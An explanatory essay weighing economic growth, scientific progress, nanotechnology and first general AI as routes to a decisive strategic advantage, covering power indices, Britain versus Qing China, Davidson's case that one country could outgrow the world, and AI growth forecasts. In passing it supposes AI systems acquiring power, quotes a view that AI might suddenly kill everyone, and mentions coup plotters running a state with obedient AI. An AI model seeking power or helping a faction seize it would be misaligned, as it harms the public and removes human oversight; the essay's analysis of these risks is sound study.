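# What will decide power in the future: economic growth, scientific progress, nanotechnology or the first general AI

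## The question, the four candidates and how power is measured

Power is an actor's ability to get its way when others resist, whether by force, by wealth or by making them dependent. For most of history, the main actors were states. Large companies now hold some power too, and AI systems may acquire it. People who study the long-term future disagree about what could give one of these actors a lasting lead over the rest. Four candidates come up most often: faster economic growth, faster scientific progress, nanotechnology, and the first general AI.

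In this debate, nanotechnology means molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to make large products using machines that place molecules with atomic precision. It does not include the coatings and powders that firms already sell as "nano". General AI (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work.

### Two processes and two thresholds

Economic growth and scientific progress happen continuously in many countries at once. One country can grow faster than another, but the advantage builds up slowly. An economy that grows two percentage points a year faster than an equally large rival needs about 35 years to become twice as large. Molecular manufacturing and general AI, by contrast, are thresholds that one actor, the first mover, crosses before anyone else. What matters from then on is when a second actor crosses the same threshold.

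The thresholds may be blurred. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale expects AI built on today's language models to take months or years to go from human level to far above it, with several projects making the climb at the same time. The more gradual the climb, the less it resembles a threshold and the smaller the advantage of being first.

The candidates can also lead to one another. Molecular manufacturing and general AI would both come from scientific progress. A general AI might then do the science that leads to molecular manufacturing; pimpale lists nanotechnology among the things that a suddenly superhuman AI could give its owner decades or centuries early. Either technology would presumably raise measured economic growth.

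That makes it easy to credit the wrong factor. A workable rule is to credit what the winner had and its rivals lacked. If three countries own general AI but only one uses it to develop molecular manufacturing in time to use that too, the deciding factor is nanotechnology. If only one country owns general AI, then AI is the deciding factor, even if that country uses nanomachines to secure its win.

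### Lead, gap and decisive advantage

A lead is how long one actor has a capability before the next actor reaches it. A gap is the difference in capability or output between leader and follower at one moment, usually expressed as a ratio. Writers often switch between the two, but the same lead can mean very different gaps. A one-year lead is a gap of 1.03 to 1 in an economy that grows at 3 percent a year, and 16 to 1 in a technology whose performance doubles every three months. Diffusion, the spread of a technology to other users or countries by trade, copying, spying or independent invention, shortens leads and narrows gaps.

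The largest claim anyone makes for a lead is that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for superiority sufficient to achieve complete world domination. An actor that used such an advantage to the full would create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The 2005 note named two of the four candidates, AI and molecular nanotechnology, as breakthroughs that might let one agency get a decisive lead and then stop others from catching up.

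Pablo's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be good enough today. A fuller text of the same entry on the forum says that domination takes much more than the ability to destroy, since a dominant actor may also have to be safe from every present and future attack.

The American atomic monopoly after 1945 shows why this second point matters. In the online reading group on Bostrom's book that KatjaGrace (2014) led in *Superintelligence 7*, one reader thought the monopoly might have been enough to dominate the world if the United States had struck Soviet cities at once and kept building bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a great part of its territory, army and factories in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would hardly have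 defeated it. The second reader has the stronger argument, because nobody has shown that the United States could have governed Russia by destroying a few of its cities.

Bostrom distinguished having an advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale combines the two, and counts an advantage as decisive only if the actor has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to halt every rival's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. The criterion of halting rivals is an improvement because an observer can check it. Including political will is riskier because will can change with a government, and an estimate of capability that depends on the current leader's scruples may be out of date after the next election.

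### Three measures

We can see who got their way only after a contest, so anyone who wants to judge power beforehand has to count resources and hope they predict the outcome. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, contrasts two views of power. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined it as influence over what others do, while Hans Morgenthau broke national power into nine components, from geography and industrial capacity to morale and the quality of diplomacy. Most researchers on conflict now follow Morgenthau because components can be quantified.

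Total output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is the simplest measure of power. Output pays for armies, laboratories and bribes, and estimates exist for most countries and go back centuries. But GDP overstates the power of very large, very poor countries. They spend most of their output on keeping their populations alive, and their governments cannot use that part for anything else.

In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley proposed correcting total output by multiplying it by output per person. The economic historian Paul Bairoch had already argued in the 1970s for combining the two figures. If *N* is population and *y* is output per person, total output is *N* × *y*, and Beckley's product is *N* × *y*². Doubling the population doubles the score, while doubling output per person quadruples it. The square is a rough adjustment with no deep theory behind it. It is meant to reflect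 that rich people leave a larger surplus and that efficient economies tend to field efficient armies.

Political scientists mostly use a third measure, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It is the average of a state's share of the world total on six indicators: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. The data come from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2022.

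Three of those six measures count people, which favours populous states. Suppose one state has 30 percent of the world's people and 20 percent each of its city dwellers and soldiers, but only 5 percent each of its energy use, steel production and military spending. Its score is 14.2 percent. A rival with 5 percent of the people, 10 percent of the city dwellers and 5 percent of the soldiers scores lower, at 13.3 percent, even though its 20 percent shares of energy use, steel production and military spending are four times as large.

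The index is also sensitive to small mistakes. When Correlates of War corrected one typing error in the number of Russian soldiers in 2000, Russia's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

A worse problem for the four candidates is that CINC contains nothing about research, software or computing power, so a country could build a general AI and its score would not change until the AI affected its energy use or military budget. Tellis (2000), in *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, started from the suspicion that the bases of power had changed and that the indices should change too. These measures also fit companies poorly. CINC scores only states, and Beckley's product would overstate the power of a small firm that has enormous output per employee but cannot tax, conscript or hold territory.

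### China and Britain in the nineteenth century

The conflict between Qing China and Britain is the standard example of how total output can mislead as a measure of power. The figures below come from the economic historian Angus Maddison and are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. The 1840 row assumes steady growth between his estimates for 1820 and 1870. The last two columns give Britain's score divided by China's, so a figure below 1 means China is ahead.

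| Year | China: total (billions) | Britain: total (billions) | China: per person | Britain: per person | Ratio by total output | Ratio by Beckley's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 229 | 36 | 600 | 1,706 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 1840 | 212 | 54 | 571 | 2,191 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| 1870 | 190 | 100 | 530 | 3,190 | 0.53 | 3.2 |
| 1913 | 241 | 225 | 552 | 4,921 | 0.93 | 8.3 |

Ranking Britain and China by GDP would have given the wrong winner in both of the wars they fought in the mid-nineteenth century. China's GDP was almost four times Britain's in 1840 and still slightly larger in 1913. Yet Britain won the First Opium War of 1839–42, took Hong Kong and forced China to open five ports to British trade. In the second war, British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860.

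Subsistence explains much of this. It took roughly 400 of these dollars per person a year, which was about two-thirds of Chinese output in 1820 but less than a quarter of Britain's. Total output even grew while China fell behind. Maddison estimates that China's GDP nearly tripled between 1700 and 1820, almost entirely through population growth. *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2021) dates China's decisive fall behind Europe in output per person to the years after 1700.

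Britain held much of India by 1840, but even adding the output of the whole subcontinent to Britain's gives about $175 billion for that year, which is still less than China's. By 1870 the British Empire did produce more than China, about 24 percent of world output against 17 percent. But counting the empire's output treats conquered territory as a cause of the power that conquered it.

Beckley's product does better, but it still puts the two countries roughly level at the time of the first war, which Britain won easily. It also squares income per person, which magnifies any error in the income estimates. Broadberry and colleagues put Chinese output per person at $600 in 1840, while their critic Peter Solar prefers a mid-century figure of $535, 11 percent lower. With Maddison's population figures, Britain scores 0.89 times as high as China using the first estimate and 1.12 times as high using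 the second, so the choice of estimate changes which country leads.

No measure of output shows how many resources a government can deploy in a confrontation. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that the pay of soldiers and officials came to about 2.1 percent of Chinese output in 1840. China had the resources in some sense, but the Qing state did not control them.

GDP is still a fair guide to long wars of attrition. In both world wars the side with the larger combined economy won, but that advantage began to matter only after the quick campaigns had failed, at the Marne in 1914 and outside Moscow in 1941. The product is a better guide to peacetime standing or a short war, as long as the ratio is well away from 1.

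The choice of measure still matters. At market exchange rates, the United States produced about $30.8 trillion in 2025 and China about $19.6 trillion, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. Their populations are roughly 340 million and 1.4 billion, so the ratio on Beckley's product is about 10 to 1. At purchasing power parity, which values the same goods at the same price in both countries, China has the larger total. Claims that China has overtaken the United States, or never will, usually depend on which measure is used.

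### Five tests for a candidate

Whatever the measure, five things determine whether a candidate can decide who holds power.

The first consideration is how large a gap a candidate can open, which depends heavily on where the actor starts. Readers in KatjaGrace's group debated an estimate that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even this would give it only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A country that already produces a quarter of world output needs barely more than a threefold rise to outproduce everyone else together. An invention that is decisive for a government can therefore be merely lucrative for a start-up. One reader objected that matching the world's armies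 might be enough, without outproducing the whole world. Both would then need a smaller rise, but the start-up would still be just as far behind the state.

The second test is how quickly a gap opens. Britain's took a century, which gave rivals several generations to notice and reform, though China's rulers made little use of that time. If a gap opened in a month, rivals would have almost no time to do either.

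How long a lead lasts also depends on how easily others can copy it. A capability that exists as a file or an idea can leak in an afternoon, while one that needs rare materials or a very large factory spreads slowly even when everyone knows how it works. Pimpale contrasts nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium or plutonium, with cyberweapons, which need only a computer. Copying is the most common reason impressive leads have come to little, and people who simply claim that the front-runner will win tend to ignore it.

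The fourth test is whether being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. Ordinary wealth has this effect weakly, through investment, and an AI that improves AI might have it strongly. Researchers at RAND use the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The last consideration is whether a lead can be converted into control. A rival with a tenth of the leader's output and a few hundred nuclear missiles can still refuse to obey. Rich firms are vulnerable too, and Christiano thought a government was more likely to seize the assets of an economically dominant company than such a company was to start seizing the world's.

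A candidate that fails the test of size or conversion is ruled out, however well it does on the other three. Those three determine how long the opportunity lasts, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. An advantage that rivals can copy within two years may still be decisive if its owner needs only one year to turn it into control. An advantage that grows slowly may also be decisive if nobody can copy it and it never stops growing.

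## Economic growth: when faster growth makes one country dominant

Economic growth is the slowest of the four candidates and has the longest record. Countries have often outgrown a particular rival, and some became great powers, but no country has outgrown all the others combined. Since 2025, a few researchers have argued that general AI could make this possible because growth might keep speeding up.

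### Projecting relative size

Suppose country A grows at a yearly rate *g* and country B at a yearly rate *h*. If A's output is *R*₀ times B's today, the ratio after *t* years is

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ × ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*))^*t*

If two countries both grow at 2 percent, or both at 20 percent, the ratio between the sizes of their economies stays the same, and so do their shares of combined output. If country A grows at 5 percent a year and country B at 2 percent, the ratio of A to B rises by 2.9 percent a year and doubles in about 24 years. If both economies started at 100, they would then be at 322 and 161. Dividing 70 by the difference in growth rates, in percentage points, gives a quick estimate of the doubling time.

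A country's share of world output is different from the ratio of its output to everyone else's, though people often confuse the two. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so its ratio to everyone else is about 1 to 3. Doubling that ratio to 2 to 3 would raise its share to about 40 percent, not 50.

Forecasters also tend to extend a fast rate for too long. China grew by about 10 percent a year in the three decades to 2010. At that rate, its output would have quadrupled by 2025, but it reached only about two and a half times its 2010 level. Exchange rates can also hide real growth. At market rates, China's economy fell from about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2025, although its real output grew faster than America's throughout.

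A third mistake is to treat a high growth rate as a modest claim. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise people to guess how much richer a country will be in 15 years before working out the annual growth rate. Doubling a country's wealth in that time takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year makes a country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

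### What faster growth did for Britain, the United States and China

The table compares each of three countries with the rival it was overtaking. The first two rows use Maddison's estimates. The third uses purchasing power parity and is more approximate.

| Faster grower and rival | Period | Growth per year: faster grower | Growth per year: rival | Ratio at start | Ratio at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
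| Britain and China | 1820–1870 | 2.1% | −0.4% | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| United States and Britain | 1870–1913 | 3.9% | 1.9% | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| China and United States | 1980–2025 | about 9% | 2.7% | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Britain's growth was slow by modern standards. During the Great Divergence, when industrial Europe pulled away from the rest of the world, the ratio of Britain's output to China's doubled only about every 29 years. Britain was powerful enough to win the Opium Wars while its total output was still smaller than China's.

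The United States became the world's largest economy about 55 years before it became the leading power. It passed Britain in total output in the early 1870s and China by about 1890, and by 1913 its output was more than twice Britain's. Yet in 1939 its army still had fewer than 200,000 soldiers. By 1945 about 12 million Americans were in uniform, and the country was the strongest in the world.

Most of that lag was political. Fareed Zakaria argued in *From Wealth to Power* (1998) that the nineteenth-century United States was rich, but its federal government was too weak to draw on that wealth. Once the government decided to act, it moved fast. It raised an army of nearly four million within 19 months of entering the First World War, then sent most of the soldiers home.

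China's military power still lags behind its economic output. In 1996, after 16 years of fast growth, its navy could not counter the two aircraft carrier groups that the United States sent towards Taiwan during a crisis. China overtook the United States in output at purchasing power parity in the mid-2010s. At least a decade later, it has more warships than the United States but still spends only about a third as much on its armed forces at market exchange rates.

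A country can also lose ground while its economy grows. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a study by the American president's Council of Economic Advisers. The European economy grew in most of those years, but others grew faster.

The council's larger question was whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence. Over the past 25 years poor countries have mostly been catching up with rich ones, so a divergence would reverse the trend. The evidence that it might happen is that the United States leads in the inputs to AI. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for Chinese companies, and the United States had about 74 percent of the computing power in the AI clusters that researchers could identify in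 May 2025. But those clusters accounted for only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and the investment figures leave out Chinese public spending, which one estimate put at $56 billion for 2025.

Countries differ much less in results than in inputs. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a Microsoft finding that seven countries had models among the world's best 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. Britain's industrial lead over China lasted for generations. For an 11-month lead in AI to produce a gap of similar size, growth would have to become far faster than any rate in the table above.

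### Growth that speeds up as it goes

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson argues that faster growth could make one country dominant. Ordinary growth is limited, he says, because a country can spend its output on more machines but can't buy many more workers, whose number depends on births and migration. General AI and capable robots would remove this limit. The country could spend output on chips and robots that do the work of extra people, spend what they produce on still more of them, and so on.

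The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew, a pattern known as superexponential growth. This would require robots to improve along with AI, because Davidson assumes that machines take over physical as well as cognitive work.

The essay illustrates the pattern with a hyperbolic equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the number of years, and *k* is the strength of the feedback from size to growth. At any moment the growth rate equals *k* times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If *k* is 0.001, a leader with an output of 60 grows at 6 percent a year at first, and a follower with an output of 40 grows at 4 percent.

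| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6% | 40 | 4% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 9% | 50 | 5% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 15% | 67 | 7% | 2.3 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 60% | 100 | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 150% | 111 | 11% | 13.5 | 93% |

If the two economies had kept growing at 6 and 4 percent, they would have reached 144 and 72 in year 15, a ratio of 2 to 1. The hyperbolic case looks much the same for the first ten years. Nearly all of the divergence comes in the last few years, so a trailing country that waits for clear evidence may see it too late.

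Throughout the example, the follower stays 8.3 years behind the leader on the same path. The gap between their economies widens because the amount they grow in 8.3 years becomes much larger.

The equation can't hold for the full 16.7 years, because the leader's output would then be infinite. Mathematicians call such growth singular. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI progress might accelerate, warns against confusing it with growth that is merely superexponential. Growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent a month is superexponential, but it doesn't show that a singularity is coming. The time needed to build each new generation of machines could stop the acceleration long before the 16.7 years are up.

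Davidson's conclusion holds even without infinite output. If no economy can double in less than a year, the leader is still 8.3 years ahead once both countries reach that limit. That lead is then worth 8.3 doublings, so the leader's output is about 320 times the follower's. In Davidson's milder example, a country that is 50 percent larger than another is 14 years ahead at today's 3 percent growth. If output comes to double every two years, that lead makes it 128 times as large.

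### Trade and the need for half of world output

In the example each country grows on its own, but real countries trade, and a group of countries that trade freely behaves more like one large economy. If the United States, with a quarter of world output, tried to grow alone, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this objection and now says that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

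The threshold of one half assumes that *k* is the same on both sides. If it differs, a leader with a share *s* of world output pulls ahead when *s* / (1 − *s*) is greater than the rest of the world's *k* divided by the leader's. If better technology gives the leader twice the rest of the world's *k*, it needs more than a third of world output. With a quarter, it would need a *k* more than three times as high as everyone else's.

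Davidson sees two ways to pass half of world output. The United States could do it alone if AI did for it what industry did for Britain, whose share rose eightfold, from 1 to 8 percent, between 1500 and 1900. Multiplying the American share of 25 percent by eight would give an impossible 200 percent, so Davidson multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 percent of world output. China, which now has about a fifth, would go from 1:4 to 8:4, or two-thirds of the total.

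That arithmetic is sound. The ratio of Britain's share to the rest of the world's rose from 1:99 to 8:92, a factor of 8.6, and applying that factor to the United States would give it 74 percent. The choice of dates is harder to defend, because steam-powered industry hardly existed before the late eighteenth century. On Maddison's figures, Britain's share rose from about 2.9 percent in 1700 to 9 percent in 1870. That is a 3.3-fold increase in the ratio, which would give the United States about 53 percent. From 1820 to 1870 the ratio rose only 1.8-fold, which would give it about 38 percent. Whether the British precedent implies a United States share above half therefore depends on when the Industrial Revolution is taken to have begun.

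The other way is an alliance. Davidson adds up the United States (25 percent), the European Union (15), Japan (4), the United Kingdom (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5) and gets just over half of world output at market exchange rates, a margin too thin to rely on. At purchasing power parity, the same countries produce less than 40 percent. Purchasing power parity is the better measure for a bloc that has cut itself off, because it is closer to what the bloc could make at home, while market rates better reflect what it could buy from abroad.

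### Foreign suppliers

Even a country with 60 percent of world output can't make everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and many other steps in chip production take place in one or two countries. A leading country that suddenly stopped trading would have to reproduce decades of engineering done elsewhere.

Davidson replies that the leader would soon recover from the break, because the economy would be doubling every year or faster. If the break cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. It could also decouple gradually, or use the threat of a break to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

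The reply depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If the leader starts with an output of 60 and falls to a third of that, while the rest of the world starts with 40 and falls to half, each side has 20 and the leader's advantage is gone. A near-monopolist such as ASML could also refuse the leader's terms and sell to the second-best AI power. So the objection is stronger than Davidson allows, at least in the early years before the leader has copied what it used to import.

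### Copying

The objection that troubles Davidson most is diffusion, in which followers copy what the leader has to invent. This is how Japan, South Korea and China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly with training methods that American companies had developed. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a published graph of performance against computing time helped rivals reproduce the approach. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

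In the equation, copying raises the follower's *k*. If the follower gets 50 percent more growth from each unit of output than the leader does, its output of 40 grows at 6 percent a year, the same rate as the leader's output of 60. Both economies then accelerate together and the ratio stays at 1.5 permanently, so a moderate amount of copying is enough to stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

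Markets would also encourage robot production to spread abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to other countries. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI systems to build better robots in German factories. Those robots stay in Germany and build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban some of American companies' most profitable sales.

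Davidson thinks a government might do so in two situations. A small group that had seized power in a coup could use obedient AI systems to run the state and block any trade that helped rivals. Or the United States and its allies could extend their controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Copying could also be too slow. If invention speeds up a hundredfold in one country while engineers elsewhere still need a year to take apart a product and reproduce it, their copy will be behind by what used to be a century of progress. But those engineers would probably have AI too, even if it was worse than the leader's, and the tools that speed up invention should also speed up copying. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, but that nobody knows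 whether it would. History gives reason for doubt, since large, open economies have rarely kept a productive technology to themselves for long.

### The precedent for later break-ups

When a bloc outgrows the rest of the world, its members learn that some of them could outgrow the others in the same way. If 100 people have equal shares of world output and 51 of them trade only with each other, those 51 can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc.

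Davidson offers four replies. Some groups take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together. AI might help members make binding promises not to split. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop a faction from leaving. Davidson finds the replies about ideology and government most convincing.

The reply from government works well for one country but doesn't work for an alliance, which Davidson considers the most likely version of the plan. By his figures, the United States produces about half of the alliance's output. Once the alliance had outgrown everyone else, the United States would be close to the size it needed to outgrow its allies too, and the allies can work this out in advance.

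### Space, and the case of a single company

A country might also get ahead by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could produce far more than everyone on Earth. It is unclear whether one country would win the race for space. If a country with 60 percent of world output could claim only 60 percent of the solar system, the race would leave countries' relative shares unchanged.

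Claiming resources in space might still make a temporary lead permanent. A leader with 90 percent of output would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others would then catch up unless it had already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources. Davidson presents outgrowing the world as a route to dominance that breaks no international norms, but claiming those resources probably would break them, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from appropriating any part of space.

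A single company faces a harder task. In Davidson's scenario, it first gains a monopoly on the best AI, and with it nearly all of the world's cognitive work. It then needs more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. The world has about $400 trillion of this capital, far too much to buy. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. Its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

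Davidson estimates that soon after general AI arrives, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that pace the company would need almost nine years, even if nobody else built anything. In a later note, Davidson puts the odds somewhat higher, because the company might start building only after its AI had improved itself much further. A company would be better than a country at refusing trades that help its rivals, but its own government would have to let it acquire the industrial base of a great power. Davidson calls the outcome plausible but unlikely. The hardest assumption to believe is that the government would not intervene.

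### Will growth accelerate at all?

All of this assumes that AI makes growth much faster, and most economists don't expect it to. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents gave one forecast of American growth with all things considered and another that assumed rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median answers for yearly growth.

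| Group | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. Even if it happened, the median economist expected growth no faster than in the 1950s and 1960s. They pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity across the economy, and that energy, chips and an ageing population could hold AI back. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. The survey is limited because fewer than 150 of the nearly 4,900 experts invited completed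 it, and because it closed before most of the AI progress of 2026.

Published forecasts are much further apart. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 from 2023 to 2025, with AI adding between 0.07 and 30 percentage points to annual growth. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He estimates that AI can affect about 20 percent of tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Automating a task saves 27 percent of its labour cost, and labour is a little over half of all costs. Multiplying these estimates gives a productivity gain of 0.7 percent over the decade.

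Small changes to the inputs change the result a great deal. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a median result of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times as much. The formula leaves out new products and AI that does research, so it can't produce explosive growth whatever the inputs.

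The research group Epoch AI built a model in which AI takes over tasks as computing power grows. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI does 50 to 70 percent. According to Cunningham, the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years. The model describes the world economy as a whole, and if every country grew at 30 percent, none would gain on the others.

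People who build AI tend to expect faster growth than economists do. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, on an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s. Elon Musk has made a claim that will be easier to check. The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026) reports that he expects American growth of about 4 percent in 2027, while the Federal Reserve's median forecast is 2.4 percent. Amodei and Musk both run companies that need investors to believe in AI.

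Economic growth may not decide which country becomes dominant. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's main expectation, that growth stays at about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

Anthropic's economists are more careful than its chief executive. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out three scenarios for the United States without saying which is most likely. In the modest scenario, output by 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, compared with 8.3 percent in the substantial scenario and 32 percent in the extreme one (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Growth reaches 15 percent a year only in the extreme scenario, which assumes that AI repeatedly improves itself and that businesses adopt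 it very quickly (Financial Express, *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*).

Comparisons of these forecasts often mix up yearly rates and totals. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71 percent and the 18 percent in one of the economist Anton Korinek's earlier scenarios. But the first figure covers ten years and the second covers one, so the difference in yearly growth is about 250-fold. The Council of Economic Advisers listed a growth rate of 45 percent a year, from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in the same column as estimates of the total gain over a decade. A total gain of 45 percent over ten years is 3.8 percent a year. If the United States made that ten-year gain and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise from 25 to 33 percent.

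The dispute is over how much growth will be limited by bottlenecks, the parts of the economy that AI does little to improve. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking would add only 20 percent to output, because they make up about 20 percent of the American economy. The arithmetic is correct, but the sceptical conclusion depends on AI never doing much for care, construction or hospitality. Moll and Imas make a better case for scepticism. They accept that AI capabilities are exploding, and cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. They still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable.

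They argue that double-digit growth needs five things at once. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on the goods that machines make, instead of on personal services or scarce land. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. And AI has to automate research, so that technological progress keeps accelerating.

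The conditions about spending and buyers matter less when the aim is power, because a government that wants to dominate can buy the output itself and direct it towards more chips, robots and weapons. The United States did something similar in the Second World War, when its output grew by more than 15 percent a year from 1941 to 1943. That boom drew on millions of unemployed people and ended with the war, but AI workers would be an even larger reserve of labour. Forecasts for a peacetime consumer economy may therefore understate how fast a determined state could grow.

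Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a wager on whether American output per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from Moll and another backer. At those odds, the yes side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Its members probably believe the chance is higher, since money would be worth less to them in a world that had suddenly become so rich.

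The last table shows how long the United States would take under the main forecasts to go from a quarter to half of world output if the rest of the world kept growing at 3 percent a year.

| Forecast or scenario | American growth per year | Years to reach half of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues: economists, all things considered | 2.5% | never |
| Karger and colleagues: economists, rapid AI progress, late 2040s | 3.5% | about 230 |
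| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 57–114 |
| Karger and colleagues: AI experts, rapid AI progress, late 2040s | 5.3% | 50 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 10–17 |
| Korinek and colleagues: extreme scenario | 15% | 10 |

Under the economists' forecasts, growth will not make any country dominant this century. Under Amodei's, it could make one dominant within two decades, but only if other countries do not share in the boom. If American growth of 15 percent raised growth in the rest of the world to 10 percent, the United States would need 25 years instead of 10 to become dominant.

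## Scientific progress: whether the inventor or the adopter gains

Scientists publish most of what they find, and other countries can use it without having paid for the research. A country can therefore discover more than its rivals without becoming more powerful than they are. The value of a scientific lead depends on how long the discoverer has the result to itself and on who uses it best afterwards.

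### Why scientific leads are short

Scientists earn credit by publishing first, so most give a discovery away as soon as they can show it is theirs. Companies also publish results that are worth more to them as publicity than as secrets. On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts online, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

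Secrecy has limited value because other people often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Such lists don't show how common repeated discovery is, since they leave out everything that only one person found. It probably happens because people with the same training, tools and open questions tend to reach the same answers.

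AI seems to strengthen this tendency. In the summer of 2026, two groups submitted proofs of the same result in quantum encryption on the same day. Scientific American reports that both groups credited the core ideas to a newly released OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and that members of both had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month. The groups have since discussed combining their papers, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. When anyone can buy the tool that makes a discovery, good questions are what is scarce, and researchers discuss those openly.

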